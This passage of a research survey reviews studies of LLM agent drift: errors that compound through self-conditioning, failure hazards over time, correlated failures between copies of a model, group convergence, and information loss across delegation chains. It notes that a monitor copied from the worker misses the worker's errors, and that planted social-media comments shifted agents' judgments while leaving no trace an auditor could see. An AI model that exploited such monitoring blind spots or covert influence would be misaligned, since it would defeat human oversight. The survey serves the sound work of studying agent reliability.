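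The jump is weak evidence about forgetting. In runs without the store, the software still worked out which plan the full system would have followed but never showed it to the agent, so the score of 100% means that the agent did not happen to follow a plan it hadn't seen. With the store, code enforced the plan. Only two of the three runs without the store produced a score, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The experiment supports the distinction, since better recall of details can't help an agent whose context no longer contains the goal. It gives no curve of drift over time, because abandonment was complete from the start.

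### Failures that cluster and feed on themselves

The lost-intent formula implies that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, if errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gathers evidence that they are not. In one coding system based on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but the rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit.

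That does not prove that one failure causes the next, because hard tasks produce more failures of every kind. Suppose agents fail 2% of steps on four fifths of tasks and 40% of steps on the rest, and steps within a task fail independently. Across all tasks, a step then fails 34% of the time after a failure and 7% after a success, even though no failure influences another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the same warning about most of its evidence.

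Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by inserting errors deliberately. A model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The team counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. They rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

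The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models showed it too, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, so context length did not cause their decline. Removing earlier turns from view reduced the effect, while prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

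The error rate under self-conditioning can level off. Suppose the chance of an error is a + bF, where F is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. If b is below 1, the error rate levels off at a/(1 − b). If b is 1 or more, it keeps rising until nearly every answer is wrong. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.8, the limit is 10%, five times the rate at the first turn. The error rate approaches this limit extremely slowly, because each new answer changes a longer history by less. F averages about 6% after 32 turns and 8% after 1,000, so over any realistic task the agent would seem to be getting steadily worse.

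Reasoning removed the effect in arithmetic but did not always prevent inherited drift in the trading simulation. One possible reason is that the correct method in arithmetic is still obvious after a wrong total, while an agent could mistake 30 quarters of consistent investment for a policy. The trading agent also has to sell off a portfolio, whereas the arithmetic agent only has to compute the next sum.

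In other experiments, reported in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), first errors came early and accuracy per step never recovered afterwards. Such errors are absorbing states, which a process enters and does not leave. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 runs, with averages of 10 to 33 steps on three benchmarks and a maximum of 200. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in a collection of the same size, agents often did not correct their first mistake and seldom noticed what they had done wrong.

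The timing of failure varies by model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) put agents in a simulated test of patience, in which an agent failed if it ate before 20 minutes were up. The paper measured the hazard, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail at a given minute. GPT-4o mini's hazard was low and nearly flat. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, the hazard was concentrated in the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and rose again after minute 14.

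Each hazard shape gives a different curve for the share of agents that have failed. A flat hazard gives the lost-intent formula. An early peak gives a curve that levels off, though no pull causes it. If 10% of the remaining agents fail in each of the first three minutes and none fail afterwards, the share stays at about 27%. With a late rise, the curve flattens and then steepens again, so a developer who stopped the test at minute 10 would wrongly conclude that it had levelled off.

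Sudden failure is therefore a third pattern, alongside constant bias and mean reversion. Those two move every agent a little at each step, apart from noise. With sudden failure, most agents stay on target while a few are far off. The average is then misleading, as it was for the rewriting chains that settled in two clusters, and the difference is visible only in individual runs.

A failure that looks sudden may build up inside the model. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5 7B while it carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. In 98.9% of comparisons, the classifiers ranked a run that would fail above one that would succeed, three steps in advance. This would be a useful warning, but it doesn't establish gradual drift, since the activations may reflect early on that the task is too hard for the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen,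 Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

### Copies that fail together

When agents work in sequence, it matters whether they make the same mistakes. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment on pairs of agents, the first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, while the second agent's model varied. Each pairing handled 6,000 retail and financial missions, which ordinary code scored as passed or failed.

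| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, among missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| Smaller model from the same developer | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| Model from another developer | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.5% |

Two copies of the same model failed together on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The smaller model's lower overlap is misleading, because it often failed alone. The odds ratio is a fairer measure. It divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. The ratio was 784 for two copies, 131 for the smaller model and 107 for the other developer's model, and the last two did not differ significantly.

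In a handoff, a bad output from the first agent can cause the second to fail, so some of this overlap may not come from shared weaknesses. But pairing different models, rather than two copies of one, also reduced joint failures in two arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, so copies of a model do share weaknesses. Different models still failed together far more often than chance would predict, probably in part because some missions are hard for any model.

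This suggests that copies of one model in a hierarchy share much of their β and m. It also limits how much checking can help. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the monitor in a chain of agents is often another agent, and a monitor that is a copy of the worker will tend to miss errors it would have made itself.

The experiment does not measure how drift changes with depth, because it has only one handoff and records whether a contract failed, not how far or in which direction the agents drifted. Its result also can't be treated as a rule for longer chains. The second copy failed 92% of the time after the first had failed and 1.4% of the time after it had succeeded. If those rates applied at every handoff, the failure rate would fall from 39% to 15% as the chain got longer, which would imply, absurdly, that adding agents prevents most failures. The rates differ so much largely because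 some missions are harder than others.

### Groups that depart from their members' defaults

Copies of a model that interact repeatedly can end up making a choice that none of them would have made alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The team extracted four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate groups far too large to run directly.

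In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened agents' initial preference and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Agents based on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents chose between "her" and "his" in nearly the same way across all four models, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

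Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Two agents were enough for one model and word pair, but for another, chance still affected the outcome in groups of about 10,000.

These groups level off in the sense that nearly all reach agreement, but they don't settle at the members' individual default. A developer who averages uninstructed briefs from single agents could therefore mispredict where a team that confers will settle, even in direction. The result doesn't carry over directly to a hierarchy, where an instruction passes each layer once and agents earn no points for agreeing. Group size also differs from depth, since a manager with a thousand subordinates has only one layer of delegation.

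### How deep the delegation experiments go

Many studies of delegation compare one handoff with none. For example, *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) has a design that fits the question but stops after one handoff. A principal agent receives a task and may pass on a changed version, and the subordinate sees only that version. The subordinate is in the position of an agent halfway down the support hierarchy, but there is no third agent to receive its version of the task.

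Even one handoff can greatly improve or worsen results. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy when a model delegated questions. For questions about events after the model's training data ended, delegation could reduce accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better when it used the tools itself. By contrast, in the 1,200 runs of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), requiring an agent to use subagents raised the share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%. Losses at one handoff therefore depend heavily on the task, so it is doubtful that a single ε fits all chains.

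*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measures drift at successive handoffs. Agents judged 32 cases in sequence, each agent relying partly on the previous one's conclusion, and some also saw a coordinated set of social media comments. The study measures drift from the stance each model takes on the evidence alone, so zero drift is closer to m than to the objective. As the title suggests, later agents tended to return toward their own stance, which would be mean reversion to a default. Drift was 0.032 higher on the study's scale when every agent saw the comments than when only the lead agent did. The agents almost never repeated the comments' claims, so an auditor reading their messages would have missed the influence.

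Experiments on passing information have used longer chains. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tracked messages through six handoffs between agents instructed to re-encode them faithfully. Strong models showed no telephone-game effect, but a weak model's losses depended heavily on the message format. A planted wrong name that was present at the third handoff was still there at the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Even the lowest figure implies 94% retention per handoff and a half-life of 11 handoffs. Agents that copy faithfully preserve errors as well as objectives. A name is a special case, though, because a model has no default name to return to, whereas it does have a prior for how long a support ticket should take.

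The longest of these chains, in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), had eight agents. Each agent explored an artificial world for one "life" and left a short note for its successor. All six models lost information at the handoffs, and a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. An agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss when it wrote the same kind of short note, so the note's length was not the main problem.

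That endpoint fits both kinds of curve. If each handoff keeps 79% of what the chain has learned and each agent adds one life's worth, eight agents reach about four lives, and the total can never exceed 4.8. If each handoff instead loses a fixed 0.57 of a life, eight agents also reach about four, but the total keeps growing without limit. With sixteen agents, the first chain would reach 4.7 lives and the second 7.4.

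None of these longer chains tests full delegation, where each layer turns the instruction it received into new instructions for the next. Agents in the relays were asked to make faithful copies, those writing notes passed on what they had learned about a world, and those in the judging chains passed on opinions. A direct test would give the same objective to hierarchies of different depths, such as two, four, eight and sixteen layers, and score the bottom layer's work against the original request.
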